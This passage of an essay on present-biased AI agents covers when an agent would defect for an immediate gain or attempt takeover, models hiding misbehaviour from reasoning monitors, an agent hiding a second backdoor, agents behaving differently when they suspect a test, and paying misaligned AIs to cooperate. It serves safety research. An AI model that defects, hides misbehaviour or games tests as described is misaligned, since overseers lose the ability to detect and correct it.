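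A failed attempt could also serve as a warning, but the warning's value would depend almost entirely on how people respond. Suppose ten companies each run an AI that will attempt something drastic given a 25% chance of success. If the first failure leads all ten companies to withdraw their systems, the chance that any attempt succeeds is 25%. If nobody reacts and all ten AIs make an attempt, it is 94%.

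The most useful warnings might come from minor cases. An agent that gives up 18 points later to take 12 now might also give up 18 million later to take 12 million now, if its β is the same at both scales. Developers could learn about a dangerous bias from something like a $3.50 refund, if they recognised it as a preference reversal and not as ordinary greed.

Developers could also respond badly by training the model against the lapses they catch, which may teach it to hide them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

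An impulsive agent's attempt can still be well prepared, because someone else, such as a criminal, a careless administrator or another AI, may have done the preparation. Joining an attack already under way takes much less patience than planning one.

### Many copies make many choices

Opportunities for a large gain may be rare for any one agent. Suppose one decision in 100,000 offers a gain that a present-biased agent would defect to take. An agent that makes 100 decisions a day would then go almost three years, on average, before it first defected.

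Companies run many agents at once, though. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents concurrently on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If each made 100 decisions a day, together they would make a million. The chance of a day without a lapse would be 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%, and the expected number of lapses would be about ten a day.

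This assumes that openings turn up independently, which may not be true for copies of one model working on one problem. Suppose the copies work in groups of 1,000, and all the copies in a group see the same openings and respond in the same way. The chance of any lapse on a given day falls to about 1%, but each lapse involves 1,000 copies. Of the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, about 700 took part. There is no evidence that present bias played any role, but the episode shows that many agents in the same situation can go wrong together, even if not all of them do.

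Most lapses would be far less serious than an attack on humanity. When the invoice agent misuses a password, it loses one employer. But the argument from dependence works only if every copy with a serious chance to attack holds back, because a single attack could end people's support for all of them.

### What a clean record shows

The invoice agent followed the approval rule for three thousand invoices. A statistician can turn this record into an upper bound on how often it lapses, by finding the lapse rate p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

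(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05.

This gives p of about 0.1%, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. The company can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the agent lapses on at most one invoice in a thousand.

Suppose that only 30 of the invoices tempted the agent, because a password was within reach and the backlog was large. The other 2,970 provide no evidence about how the agent responds to temptation. With 30 clean trials, the upper bound for tempting cases is about 9.5%.

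The two bounds are consistent as long as temptations stay equally rare. Among a million similar invoices, 10,000 would be tempting, and a lapse rate of 9.5% would produce 950 lapses, close to the 1,000 that the first bound allows. The bounds diverge when the company moves the agent to a job where one case in ten is tempting. Applying the first bound would still give at most 1,000 lapses in a million cases, but the second allows 9,500.

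Even the bound of 9.5% may be too optimistic, because it applies only to temptations like those the agent has already faced. If the agent's threshold is 380 invoices and all 30 backlogs were smaller, it would have refused every time, and its refusals would not show what it would do with a backlog of 400.

### Tests that vary the size and nearness of the gain

A company could create the missing cases by planting opportunities to defect and varying the size of the gain and how soon the agent would receive it. An agent with present bias should lapse more often as a gain of fixed size gets closer. Testing five sizes and four delays, with 300 trials of each combination, would take 6,000 trials. If the agent never lapsed, the company could put an upper bound of about 1% on the lapse rate for each combination. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials of each combination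 without a lapse.

A naive present-biased agent should be easier to catch this way than one that is waiting for an opening, since it has no plan to conceal. But if it suspects a test, it will expect less from the opening, so it may not take it.

Nobody can safely test the largest temptations either. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) faces the same difficulty with risk aversion. It proposes training AIs to be cautious in gambles worth less than $1,000 and testing them on gambles worth up to $100,000, but concedes that there is "still a huge gulf" between these and a real chance to take over the world. Similarly, a β measured on invoices might not apply to a much larger prize.

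### Fewer openings, and commitments made in advance

The longer an opening stays in place, the more likely the agent is to be tempted while it is there. Suppose the backlog is large enough to tempt the agent on one day in fifty. The chance of a lapse is 2% if the company removes the password after a day, but 70% if the password stays in the folder for sixty days. Expiring passwords, narrow permissions and caps on what one approval can release all help, even if nobody has measured the agent's β.

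Restricting an agent's access limits the work it can do, and a capable agent may still find openings to defect that its supervisors don't know about. An agent with restricted access also meets fewer temptations, so its record shows less about how it would respond to one.

Another option is to reduce the agent's appetite. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* uses the analogy of a hungry dog, which works hard for treats but will also eat from a spilled stash when the trainer isn't looking. An AI that already has most of what it wants in the present would gain less by taking more. However, like a well-fed dog, it might also respond less to rewards for good behaviour.

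Commitments work best if the agent makes them while the temptation is still distant. On Tuesday, the invoice agent still prefers its future work to one misuse of a password, so it should agree to give up access to the shared folder. Thompson suggests that even a dominant superintelligence might limit its own power, for example by accepting a fixed cap on its share, because people who trusted the cap would produce more. A superintelligence that foresaw its own present bias would have a second reason to limit itself.

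Such a commitment needs an enforcer that the AI can't overrule, and there may be no such enforcer for a superintelligence. Some commitments are also hard to check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that an AI could reveal to its developers one backdoor it had hidden in some code and keep another for later use. A promise covering every copy of the AI would be even harder to verify.

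Developers might also make the agent more patient overall, for instance by steering its activations as Mráz and Shenk did. A present-biased agent would then refuse larger immediate gains, but an AI waiting for an opening would also become better at waiting. Thompson warns against giving AIs short-term preferences, which some researchers hope would make them seek less power. He thinks a powerful AI with such preferences might seize resources in especially harmful ways.

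### Paying an AI now or later

Some researchers propose paying misaligned AIs so that they have something to lose. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from Redwood Research, considers AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop later, more dangerous ones. According to the post, people would probably have to offer generous terms, because the AIs couldn't be sure of being paid.

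Forethought's proposal would keep the price of cooperation low by training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them. In its example, an AI gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) from w dollars. It has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. A payment worth $394 today is enough to make it cooperate. If the AI discounts money at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Forethought concludes that AIs with this choice at every moment "will choose the payments every time".

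Present bias could overturn that conclusion. The utility function never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5 and a 51% chance of payment at most 0.51. Suppose the AI multiplies the utility of anything that isn't immediate by β = 0.4 and regards a successful takeover as an immediate gain. When it plans ahead, the takeover is worth 0.2 and a sufficiently large payment 0.204, so it plans to cooperate. When the opportunity arrives, the takeover is worth 0.5 and the promised payment still 0.204. No promised sum would be large enough to stop it from defecting, although $394 paid immediately would be.

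Increasing the AI's trust that people will pay can help even when promising more doesn't. If the AI is 90% sure that people will pay, a large enough promise can outweigh the takeover as long as β is above 0.56. The problem also disappears if the AI values a takeover mainly for what it could do afterwards, because β then reduces the value of the takeover and of the promised payment by the same factor.

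An immediate reward is easier to arrange if the AI itself reports the opportunity to defect. On the Friday of the backlog, using the password is worth 20 invoices more to the invoice agent than the future work it would lose. An immediate reward for reporting the password would change its choice if the reward were worth more than 20 invoices to it, but a later reward would have to be worth more than 50. The company would need to find a reward that the agent values and make sure that the agent couldn't earn it by planting passwords.

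*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours near-term payments that people can't take back, because an AI has good reason to doubt longer-term promises. Present bias strengthens the case for such payments. But people can't quickly check some of the most valuable work, including research on making AI safe. Forethought suggests paying later for this work, and calculates that an AI that discounts steadily at 10% a year would need $633 in five years in place of $394 today. A present-biased AI would want more than that, if it accepted a deferred payment at all. Paying part of the sum upfront would help, but it would also weaken the AI's incentive to do the work well. Redwood Research also asks whether AIs that seek reward would respond to distant incentives or only to those their developers provide locally. If they respond only to local ones, a deferred payment would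 not motivate them, whatever their β.

How long a deal should last depends on why the AI might break it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* uses "temporally inconsistent" to describe AIs whose values drift, and suggests short deals that both sides can renew. But for an AI with stable values and a present bias, each renewal is another chance to walk away when a temptation is near. A long deal, signed well in advance and paid in small, frequent instalments, would work better for such an AI.

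The number of copies also affects the price. If each copy cares only about its own payments, Forethought would pay each one. At 10 cents a day, 10,000 copies would cost $1,000 a day, so a company could afford to pay several times the minimum. The extra money would help with copies that doubted the company's promises, but a copy with a strong present bias and a chance to defect would need the money that day.
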